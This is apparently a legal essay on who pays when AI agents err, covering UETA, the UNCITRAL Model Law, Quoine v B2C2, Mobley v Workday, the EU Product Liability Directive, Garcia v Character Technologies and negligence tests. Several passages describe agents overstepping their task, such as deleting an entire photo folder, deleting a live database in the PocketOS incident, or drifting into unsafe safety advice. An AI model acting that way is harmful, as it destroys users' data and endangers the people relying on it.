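Another difficulty with an agent that places or accepts orders is that a contract requires agreement, and the company might not have had anyone who knew of the deal. In the United States, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote it as a model law, which takes effect only in states that enact it. Every state except New York has done so, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

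The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract between the parties that use them, "even if no individual was aware of" the programs' actions. A program can also form a contract for its user by dealing with a person. The drafters explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A shop therefore can't escape a sale merely because its staff never saw the order. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and the effect of any mistake.

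The drafters called the electronic agent a tool without a will of its own. In their comments, they added that AI might later be able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

Section 10 helps people who make a mistake when dealing with a company's program. Suppose a customer types 10 instead of 1 and orders ten kettles. The customer can cancel if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the kettles, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms, but it can avoid such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen where customers can correct their orders.

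This right covers only a person's own errors. If the shop's agent offers a £40 kettle for £4, the drafters treat that as a system error, which generally falls under the ordinary law of mistake. The same would seem to apply when a customer's own shopping agent orders ten kettles by itself. People who let software shop for them may therefore give up a protection they would have had if they had typed the order. (Whether the shop must allow the customer's agent onto its website at all is a separate dispute, at issue in Amazon v. Perplexity.)

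The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer template, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. In the version with an explanatory guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), any procedure the parties have agreed on determines to whom a system's action is attributed. Otherwise, the action is attributed to whoever used the system to perform it, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, a judge can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

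The guide also takes outside suppliers into account. Earlier UNCITRAL texts were written on the assumption that each party ran its own program, but many businesses now rent theirs and have little control over how it works. If the shop rents its refund agent from an agent builder, the refund still counts as the shop's. The shop can try to recover its loss from the builder, but the builder's terms may well disclaim responsibility, and the Model Law doesn't cover that claim.

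### Whose knowledge counts

People can sometimes escape a contract made by mistake, particularly if the other side knew of the mistake and took advantage of it. If two programs made the deal, it is hard to say who, if anyone, knew of the mistake. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, so the program lost access to outside prices. B2C2, another trader, had software that normally set its prices from the orders on the exchange. Its programmer had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins.

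On 19 April the exchange's software closed the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed ether. It bought ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth around 12 bitcoins at the market rate, for 3,092 bitcoins. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the two customers had traded by mistake. It asked the judges to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal, where anyone would have seen that the price was absurd. The majority refused, because the parties had chosen to let their programs trade and had not reserved a right to review the results. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output. The court therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from the writing of the software until the trades.

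To cancel the trades, Quoine would have needed to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and that he meant to exploit this. The programmer had chosen the price to keep the software running when the exchange had too few orders. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four judges upheld Quoine's liability for reversing the trades.

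Under the court's test, knowledge gained after programming also counts. This rightly covers a trader who discovers that its program is profiting from other people's errors and lets it keep running. That part of the test should work for AI agents, because it depends on what people did once they knew.

The other part is much harder to apply. B2C2's programmer had chosen the number 10, and a court could ask why. If the refund agent offers £4,000 for a £40 kettle, nobody at the shop, the agent builder or the developer chose that figure. The same agent might offer £40 to the next customer who sent an identical message. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should matter when a system like this makes the contract. The drafters of the UN Model Law considered listing factors for judges to use, such as the system's design and the circumstances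 of its deployment. UNCITRAL explains that they decided against this and left the matter to judges.

### Why human agency law fits only partly

Agency law already has rules for representatives who exceed their authority. A company must honour a deal if it gave the representative authority to make it, or if it led outsiders to believe that the representative had that authority (known as apparent authority). A shop that puts a clerk behind the refund desk can't go back on a refund the clerk agreed to by citing a secret instruction to refuse all refunds over £50. The rule suits AI agents too, since customers who see an agent on the shop's website have no way to know its limits.

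But software can't give the consent or owe the loyalty that agency requires. When a human agent exceeds their instructions, the principal can often claim the loss from the agent. If the principal isn't responsible for the deal, the customer can usually sue the agent for claiming authority they didn't have. An AI agent can't be sued, so the loss stays with the shop or the customer unless one of them can recover it from another company.

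Treating the software as a tool avoids these problems but removes the principal's defence that its agent acted without authority. A tool has no authority to exceed, so everything it produces counts as its user's, and only the rules on mistake can limit the result. Agency law still applies to the people and companies around the software, and UNCITRAL expressly leaves those rules in place. If a travel company uses an AI agent to book a flight for a client, for example, the company may well be the client's legal agent.

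Mobley v. Workday, a federal case in California, depends on this distinction. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, sued Workday rather than the employers in February 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. US employment discrimination statutes count an employer's agents as employers, so Workday could be directly liable if it was the employers' agent.

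On 12 July 2024 the court dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let the claim that it was the employers' agent continue (Seyfarth, *Mobley v. Workday*, 2024). According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the judge found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. The ruling depended largely on how far the software made those decisions by itself, so a company that merely sold spreadsheets to recruiters would have a far better defence.

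The agent in this theory is Workday, a company that can sign contracts, owe duties and pay damages. Its software is only the tool it used to do the work. The ruling also reverses the usual effect of agency. Attribution makes the shop in the refund case answer for what the software did in its name, whereas in Mobley the supplier may itself be liable because it is an agent.

The case has since grown but is still undecided. In May 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, provisionally allowed applicants across the country to join the age discrimination claim. About 1.1 billion applications are involved, according to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026). The court has approved notice to potential claimants and ordered Workday to hand over its customer list (SGR, *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*). Mobley filed a third amended complaint in March 2026, and in June the judge largely refused to dismiss the amended claims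 (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). The law firm Duane Morris stresses that the June decision was not a final ruling on the merits. No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anybody or was in fact the employers' agent.

### When the other side could have noticed

Suppose the shop tells its agent never to refund more than £50, and the agent promises a customer £60 for a £60 kettle. The customer has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the shop will almost certainly have to pay. If the agent promises £4,000 for the same kettle, the customer can see the mistake, and few judges would enforce the promise. Cases in between are harder. A refund promised after the deadline might be an error or the sort of goodwill that human staff often show.

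Article 8 of the UN Model Law covers such cases. Under it, a customer could not rely on the agent's promise if the shop could not reasonably have expected the agent to make it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the shop didn't expect it. This protects the shop more than the stricter form of the mistake rule in *Quoine*, which requires the other side to have actually known of the mistake or deliberately ignored the obvious. Some of the drafters thought article 8 unnecessary or even harmful, so countries can leave it out when they enact the rest.

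The first condition is hard to apply to AI agents. Companies that use them know that they sometimes invent things, so a customer could say that the shop should have expected a strange offer sooner or later. Failing to test the agent wouldn't help the shop, because UNCITRAL says that what matters is what the shop could reasonably have expected, not what it actually expected. A strict reading would therefore protect hardly anyone who uses generative AI. That can't be what the drafters wanted, since the guide describes unpredictable AI systems as the article's main concern. The more sensible reading is that the condition is met if the shop couldn't reasonably have expected an offer of roughly this kind and size, but no court has settled the point.

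The second condition is hard to apply when the customer also uses an agent. Suppose the shop's agent mentions in one message that discounts stop at 10%, then agrees to 40% in the next. The customer's agent has received both messages, but the customer has read neither. If receiving the messages counts as knowing, the customer loses the discount because of a conversation they never saw. If it doesn't, customers are better off not reading their agents' messages. Under *Quoine*, a judge would look at what the programmer knew, but the programmer knew nothing about either message.

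Businesses can settle some of this in advance through contract terms. Quoine tried to do so with a website notice saying it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". But its main terms described completed trades as irreversible, and the court found no term that let it cancel them on its own authority. A clearer clause, properly agreed, might have allowed the cancellation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting standard terms for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them by late May. Their draft is for deals between businesses. Shoppers seldom negotiate a shop's terms, and consumer law may prevent a shop from giving itself a general right to withdraw any offer its agent makes.

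## When the maker of a defective agent must pay

Contract terms can settle what the shop and its customer owe each other. But the customer usually has no contract with the agent builder or the developer, and a third party harmed by the agent may have no contract with anyone. To get money from the maker, either can try to prove negligence or, if the agent counts as a product, bring a product liability claim, which often requires no proof that anyone was careless.

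### Why it matters whether software is a product or a service

If a cracked kettle scalds someone, its manufacturer is liable however careful the factory was, whereas an electrician is normally liable only for careless work. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces this difference to American judges who wanted to spare doctors, accountants and architects from strict liability because their work depends on human judgement. Judges also tended to ask whether what caused the harm was tangible, with odd results. One appeals court dismissed product claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers had fallen severely ill. It reasoned that a book's ideas are not a product, although courts had treated aeronautical charts as products.

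An AI agent has features of both a product and a service. It handles one customer's problem at a time, as a professional would, but thousands of other customers use the same model. Sharkey would ignore tangibility and ask whether the reasons for strict liability apply, above all mass production and the risk of widespread harm. Off-the-shelf software would be a product under this test, and tailor-made software would be a service. An agent fine-tuned on one law firm's past work might, in Sharkey's view, look more like a service. Because many businesses adapt their agents a little, that exception could exclude many agents from strict liability. A court could limit the exception by asking which part failed, since the firm's adaptations seem irrelevant if the fault lies in the shared model.

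The European Union avoided the problem by defining software as a product in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. Its recitals, the explanatory preamble that helps judges interpret the articles, explicitly include AI systems and cover software whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. The Directive does not cover services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if a product needs it to work. Information is not a product either, so a claim over an agent that merely gives bad advice is doubtful, whereas the software itself causes the damage when an agent deletes files.

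### A claim over family photographs

Suppose a consumer in Lithuania subscribes to an agent that tidies home computers and tells it to remove duplicate photographs. Instead, the agent deletes the whole folder of 12,000 photographs and empties the recycle bin. An agent builder in Germany sells the subscription and wrote the software around the model, which a developer in California supplied.

The agent is software, so it is a product. The consumer must also show that it was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Poor performance alone is not enough, so an agent that misses half the duplicate pictures is still safe. An agent that destroys every picture without asking could be defective, because few people would expect it to do that.

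Judges must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses, the other products an agent will connect to and its ability to keep learning after sale. The European Union adds in the recitals that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer therefore can't defend itself merely by saying that nobody predicted the deletion. A line under the chat box warning that the assistant makes mistakes is no defence either, since a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But the release of a better agent next month doesn't in itself prove that this one was defective, which is a valuable protection in an industry that replaces its models so often.

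Under the Directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A kettle normally leaves its maker's control when it leaves the warehouse, but the builder of an agent can change it every night. Judges can take this continuing control into account, so the builder may have to meet the expectations people had when the photographs disappeared, as well as those they had at launch.

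The Directive covers only some kinds of damage, and the boundaries exclude much of what office agents get wrong.

| What a defective agent does | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Overheats a connected kettle, which scalds someone | Yes, for personal injury |
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, for destruction of data |
| Deletes pictures that a photographer uses both at home and for work | No, because any professional use of data rules out a claim |
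| Ruins a laptop that its owner uses both at home and for work | Yes, because only exclusively professional property falls outside |
| Wrongly refuses a £40 refund | No, because this is pure economic loss |
| Emails someone's bank details to a stranger | Not for the leak alone, though data protection law may help |
| Rejects job applicants because of their race | Not for the discrimination alone, though other laws may help |

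Even a successful claim over the photographs may not bring much money. If a free backup exists, the consumer may have no financial loss. If a specialist can restore the files for €1,800, the consumer can claim that sum. If the pictures are gone for good, the loss is mostly sentimental, and compensation for that depends on national law. Small claims do become more worthwhile, because claimants no longer have to bear €500 of property damage themselves, as Januschewsky (2026) notes from Austria in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

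### Proving what happened inside the agent

The consumer must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the builder holds the logs and the developer holds whatever is known about how the model behaves. Under the Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. The judge can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, and the company may have to compile new documents, so handing over raw logs may not be enough.

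A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. The recitals give the example of a product without the logging that the law requires.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

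The photograph claim fits the last case fairly well if the consumer can show what the agent was asked to do. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.

If a case is so technical that the claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link after disclosure, the court must also presume either one that the claimant shows is likely. A claimant suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works, or even how its workings make the case hard to prove. The company can rebut all these presumptions, so they lower the claimant's burden without reversing it. Judges have a lot of discretion in deciding what counts as "likely" or "excessive". Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which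 may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

### Which companies pay

The German builder is the manufacturer of the agent and is liable for defects in its components, including the model. If the model itself is defective, the consumer can also sue the Californian developer as the manufacturer of a component. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the builder's design or instructions. It would have a good defence if, for example, the builder gave the agent permission to make permanent deletions and switched off the confirmation step that the developer recommended. The builder can't use the same defence by blaming the model.

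When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative are liable too. A distributor becomes liable if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the claimant's request. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

Deployers are not on this list as such, but they can become manufacturers by writing their own agent or by putting their name on someone else's so that they appear to have made it. A shop that presents a rented agent as its own takes this risk, which it could avoid by naming the supplier.

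A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Product safety law sometimes defines "substantial". Where it doesn't, a modification qualifies only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. Connecting the photograph agent to a home's heating controls might qualify, but telling it to write more politely is very unlikely to.

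If the builder and the developer are both liable, the consumer can claim the full €1,800 from either one, under what is called joint and several liability. Whoever pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law, unless the supplier of the faulty software was a small company and the two had agreed to waive this right. Neither can use contract terms or a liability cap against the consumer.

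A manufacturer cannot use the usual defence that a defect arose after the sale if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control. It can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. That would be hard to argue about an agent that deletes too much, since the incidents involving Summer Yue and PocketOS have made the problem well known. Countries may keep stricter rules on this second defence, and Reed Smith says Finland will continue to exclude it altogether.

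If a hacker exploits a security hole in the agent, the hacker's part doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. The consumer's carelessness can reduce it, for example if they never installed an update that would have prevented the damage. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

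### The same deletion at the kettle shop

Suppose the kettle shop uses the same agent to remove duplicate customer entries. The agent deletes three years of sales records, and the shop spends €60,000 reconstructing them from invoices. The software, the defect and the evidence are the same as in the family's case, but the shop cannot claim under the Directive because it is a company, and only human beings can. A sole trader could not recover the money either, because the Directive does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes.

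The shop must therefore rely on its contract with the builder, which may cap the builder's liability, or on other national law such as negligence. Its loss is more than thirty times the family's, yet its claim is weaker. The EU excludes such claims because the Directive exists to protect people rather than businesses, and because claims over professional data could lead to too many lawsuits. Large companies can negotiate terms and pay for backups, but a three-person shop that clicked "accept" on standard terms is in much the same position as the family.

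In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help both individuals and businesses bring claims based on fault rather than product liability. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National courts therefore still apply their own rules of proof to fault-based claims.

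### When the European rules start

The new Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May changed the date from 9 December, which some summaries still give. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. Agents already on the market may not stay under those rules for long, because a substantial modification through an update or continuous learning counts as placing a new product on the market.

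Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three of the 27 that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the October press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). That makes at least four states, and there may be more, since Slovakia and the Netherlands were also heading for adoption in the autumn. Januschewsky wrote on 4 December that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament.

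A consumer generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. If a country misses the deadline, its judges must apply the old national law, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows. Someone who loses photographs in Vienna in January may therefore have a weaker claim than someone who loses them in Vilnius.

### Design, warnings and lost money in the United States

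American product liability is mostly state law made by judges. Sharkey explains that until the early twentieth century, usually only someone who had bought directly from a manufacturer could sue it, so an injured driver had no claim against a car maker that had sold the car to a dealer. Courts dropped that restriction because cars were dangerous, and later adopted strict liability because of mass production. A manufacturer is strictly liable if a product departs from its intended design, as a cracked kettle does. Copies of software seldom depart from their design, so claims about agents will mostly be that the design itself was unreasonably dangerous (a design defect) or that the maker failed to warn about a risk that wasn't obvious.

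Most courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. Some also require the claimant to describe a reasonable alternative design. In the photograph agent's case, the claimant could easily argue that the builder should have kept deleted files for 30 days or required confirmation before any large deletion. Both precautions are inexpensive and leave the agent just as useful. A claimant who blames the model has a harder task, because "train it to understand the request better" barely specifies a design. American claims may therefore be easier to bring against agent builders than against model developers, even when the model made the mistake.

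A failure-to-warn claim depends on what a reasonable manufacturer would have disclosed. The duty to warn can continue after sale if the seller learns, or should learn, that the product poses a substantial risk, so a developer can't test a model once, document the results and then ignore user reports. In both kinds of claim, courts ask something close to whether the maker acted reasonably, which makes "strict" liability less strict here than the name suggests.

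The economic loss rule further limits compensation. Product liability covers injury and damage to other property, but a user whose product merely fails to do its job or costs them money has to rely on contract. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), turbines on oil tankers broke down but damaged only themselves, and the US Supreme Court held that the companies chartering the ships couldn't recover repair costs or lost income through product liability. That was a maritime case, but most states have a similar rule.

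The claims over the two deletions therefore depend on whether files are property. American courts have disagreed about this in insurance cases. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona treated programming lost in a power cut as physical damage, but in 2003 a federal appeals court held that data were not tangible property. The family has no rule like the European one, and the sentimental value of the pictures may again go uncompensated. The shop could do better than in Europe, because American law doesn't exclude companies from claiming. If a court accepts that the sales records are property separate from the agent, the shop can argue that it suffered more than economic loss. But some states limit a business to claims under its contract if the damage was a foreseeable risk of the deal, and data loss is a fairly foreseeable risk of using a data-cleaning agent.

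### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American ruling on AI as a product concerns a chatbot rather than an agent. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to AI characters, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, had died by suicide. Among other claims, Garcia alleged that the app's design was defective. The company replied that strict product liability did not apply because the app was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

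On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida let most of the case proceed. In her order, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". At this early stage, as The Dispatch explains, a judge asks only whether the claimant could win if every allegation were true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death.

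No jury decided either. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, as a court filing on 7 January 2026 showed, and that the defendants settled four other cases too. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case. Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

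Conway's line between the app and its expressions is hard to apply to a chatbot, whose main output is words, but it should be easier to apply to an agent. A command that deletes a folder doesn't express an idea to a reader, and a missing confirmation step is plainly part of the design. But courts disagree about software that behaves differently for each user. In litigation over social media, a federal court in California examined features such as endless feeds one by one and treated them as products. A California state court refused to apply product liability to the platforms, partly because it thought of products as static and users' experiences of the platforms varied. An agent builder would surely cite the second decision. *Mobley v. Workday* is unlikely to settle the matter, since it rests on discrimination law rather than a product defect.

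### Two bills that would settle the definition

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue companies whose systems harm them. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI with a defective toy car that injures a child. The bill had evidently not become law by July 2026, when campaigners still described courts as unsure whether AI models were products.

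Those campaigners instead offered state legislatures a template bill, which Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) summarises. The bill covers only general-purpose models that took 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train and that could cause death, serious injury or disruption to critical infrastructure if left uncontrolled. It would treat such a model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The developer could not argue that the model "acted on its own", and contracts that shift the developer's liability to other businesses would be void. To decide whether a model was defective, courts would look at human control mechanisms, security and testing before release.

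The summary is inconsistent about who pays. In one place, liability "only falls on frontier AI developers", but in another, distributors and deployers can be jointly and severally liable. A small shop worried about its refund agent would need to read the full bill to find out whether it could be liable. The bill might also change little about a wrongly refused £40 refund, because the template builds on existing state law, and classifying software as a product doesn't by itself remove the economic loss rule.

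### Objections from makers

A developer can object that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use. The same model may write poems, tidy photographs and run a warehouse, and the developer seldom sees how it is used. European law partly accepts this objection, since judges consider foreseeable uses and a component maker can blame the design of the finished product. But a developer that advertises its model for controlling computers can foresee that it will sometimes delete files. Sharkey points out that California's highest court has extended strict liability to component suppliers, partly because they may be best placed to make a product safe. That reasoning is persuasive for faults that appear in every agent built on a model, but much less so for a fault that appears only when one builder uses the model in an unusual warehouse.

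Makers also say they shouldn't pay for what other people do with their products. Sharkey answers with *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which sailors fell ill from asbestos parts that others had added to ship equipment. The Supreme Court held that the equipment makers could have had a duty to warn. By analogy, Sharkey suggests, the maker of an image generator might have to add safeguards once it learns that people are retraining it to make sexual images of children. The analogy is loose, because the duty in *DeVries* applied to equipment that required the added part, and no image generator requires that retraining. Foreseeability is a better basis for Sharkey's conclusion, because a maker that knows about a common misuse and can easily prevent it has little excuse for not doing so.

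Some fear that liability will discourage innovation. Goldman, a blogger and critic of the *Garcia* ruling, writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins in such lawsuits may give claimants false hope, or that lawyers may "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". In Europe, makers can also object to the presumptions of defect and causation, which Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* describes as "claimant-friendly". Small makers also have reason to worry. Januschewsky, who builds software with a coding agent and is about to test an app with outside users, argues that the new liability rules matter more to them than the EU's AI Act does.

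Sharkey replies that liability suits a new technology because regulators don't yet know which rules to write. Companies test more carefully when they may have to pay, and lawsuits reveal hidden risks, as they have with medicines. But regulators also review medicines before sale, which Sharkey wants for AI as well, and a settlement like the one in *Garcia* ends a case before a jury hears the evidence. Goldman's second outcome seems unlikely for office agents, since the European exclusions and the American economic loss rule keep most of their errors out of product liability. Chatbots that may contribute to a death are far more exposed to product liability, and the case for making somebody pay is also strongest there.

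Open-weight developers let anyone download a model's parameters and run it, so they can't update or withdraw the copies. The EU exempts free and open-source software from product liability if it is supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product for sale becomes liable for the software's defects. The exemption won't protect every open-weight developer. A company that gives away a model to attract paying cloud customers may well be acting commercially, and a model whose licence restricts how people use it may not count as free and open-source.

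Someone who removes a model's safeguards and sells the result could count as a manufacturer under the Directive. The Future of Life Institute's template is harsher on the original developer, who stops being the manufacturer only if the alteration was unforeseeable. People who download models often remove their safeguards, so a developer would find it hard to call the removal unforeseeable. The developer would therefore have to build in protection that survives retraining, or keep the weights private.

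## What counts as reasonable care in building and running an agent

Product liability applies mainly to makers. A shop that rents an agent and names the supplier usually isn't a manufacturer, so a customer hurt by the agent's mistake will normally have to sue the shop for negligence and prove that it failed to take reasonable care. The customer can also sue the agent builder or the developer for negligence, and that may be the only claim available against them if a court treats their software as a service.

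Suppose the kettle shop sells in California. A customer reports that a kettle leaks from the base and asks for a replacement. The agent orders one and adds that the customer can keep using the old kettle until it arrives. The next morning the leak scalds the customer, whose medical bills and lost wages come to $50,000. (The figures for the shop in this section are all invented.)

### What the scalded customer must prove

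A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) applies this test to developers and deployers and concludes that American law needs adjustment rather than replacement.

The shop's duty of care depends on its relationship with the injured person, although people and companies must generally take reasonable care when they create a risk of physical harm. Using an AI agent doesn't by itself create a special duty. The general duty covers the scald but often not a wrongly refused $50 refund, because American law recognises no general duty to protect others from pure economic loss. The refused customer would need a contract claim or an exception such as negligent misrepresentation, which Jake Moffatt used against Air Canada in Canada. Developers' main duties are to make reliable software and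 to give deployers adequate instructions for using it.

To decide whether the shop breached its duty, Herbosch would ask whether it chose an agent suited to the job and how closely it supervised the work. Staff could read every reply before it goes out, read only the replies about faulty goods, or review the agent's work from time to time. Here it seems feasible to send staff any message that mentions leaks, smoke or electric shocks. If nobody can usefully supervise an agent, the court would look instead at the decision to use it and to keep using it. A shop that found two similar replies in last month's logs and changed nothing would be much harder to defend than one whose agent had never done this before.

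Having software do the work doesn't in itself raise the standard of care. In some fields, that standard may eventually require using a supervised agent, if one catches dangerous errors that people miss.

The main evidence of a developer's care is how well the agent does its intended work, which no single number can measure. A model that treats every complaint as an emergency would never have told the customer to keep using the kettle, but it would overwhelm the shop's staff with false alarms. Herbosch gives the example of medical scans, where a missed tumour usually does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up, so a careful developer might accept extra false alarms. An agent can perform worse than human staff or rival products without its developer being negligent, and at some point further training costs more than it is worth. But the developer should warn deployers that the agent makes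 mistakes and keep accurate records of its performance.

Causation may be the hardest step, because even a carefully trained model sometimes gives bad advice. Suppose the model produces ten dangerous replies for every 10,000 reports of leaks, and careful testing would have cut this to four. There is then a 60% chance that poor testing caused this reply. That is more likely than not, so the developer owes the full $50,000. If careful testing would only have cut the number to six, the probability falls to 40% and the customer gets nothing, although the developer was careless in both cases.

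Some courts avoid this all-or-nothing result in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests using the same approach for AI. The court would multiply the total harm by the probability that carelessness caused it, so the customer would receive 40% of $50,000, or $20,000. This is fairer, but the customer would still need the error rates, which the developer holds. Herbosch therefore also suggests including good logs in the duty of care, which would give companies a reason to keep them.

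The shop can also contest causation by arguing that a human clerk might have given the same advice. It might blame the developer too, while the developer blames the shop for poor supervision. Tesla has tried to shift blame to a driver in this way after a crash involving a semi-autonomous car. Blaming the other party doesn't necessarily work, because under American law one party can be negligent by enabling another's negligence. Herbosch thinks such arguments will seldom free developers from liability, and that they shouldn't, because if they did, developers would design agents to highlight the deployer's mistakes rather than to prevent harm.

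### Foreseeing the kind of harm but not the act

Nobody at the shop or the developer predicted that the agent would recommend using a leaking kettle. Yao (2026) notes more generally, in *Acting with AI*, that harm may come about in a way that the user didn't fully choose and the developer didn't specifically foresee. Some scholars conclude that negligence, which depends on foreseeability, can't deal with such cases.

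Herbosch replies that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable, as with the wrongly refused refunds. Relying on an agent known to make mistakes is like taking any other risk, and the court asks whether the risk was reasonable.

Foreseeability then depends largely on how broadly a court defines the category. Almost any error is foreseeable if the category is "the agent makes a mistake", but almost none is if the category is as narrow as "the agent tells a customer to keep using a kettle that leaks from the base". "Unsafe advice about a faulty product" seems about right for this case, and a shop that lets an agent discuss faulty kettles should have foreseen that it might give such advice.

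Herbosch's confidence depends partly on the assumption that current systems are limited to specific tasks and that their harms are easy to list. This poorly describes an agent with access to a company's email, files and cloud account. Herbosch accepts that the categories of harm may become unpredictable as systems become more general. For now, though, experience is making harms more predictable. Before the PocketOS incident, a company might have argued that nobody could expect a coding agent to delete a live database, but that argument would be much harder to make today.

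Yao would sort cases by how the person and the agent worked together. The person may have used the agent only as a tool or planned the work with it, or the agent may have drifted from the task on its own. Ordinary rules on defects and warnings would still apply to the tool cases. The kettle case looks closest to drift, since the customer asked for a replacement, not safety advice. The categories may be hard to separate in practice, because a long session with a coding agent can contain all three.

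### Comparing the cost of a check with the loss it prevents

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the amount of harm it would then do (L) and the burden of the precautions (B). Under this test, reasonable care requires a precaution if B < P × L. When a precaution removes only part of the risk, its burden should be compared with the reduction in expected loss.

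Suppose the shop's agent takes 200,000 actions a year. One in a thousand is faulty, and a faulty action costs somebody $400 on average. The shop could spend $30,000 a year on an automatic check that catches 70% of the faults.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions that get through | 200 | 60 |
| Losses from them | $80,000 | $24,000 |
| Cost of the check | $0 | $30,000 |
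| Total cost to everyone | $80,000 | $54,000 |

The check costs $30,000 and prevents $56,000 in losses, so a shop that leaves it out is negligent under the test, even though customers would suffer most of those losses.

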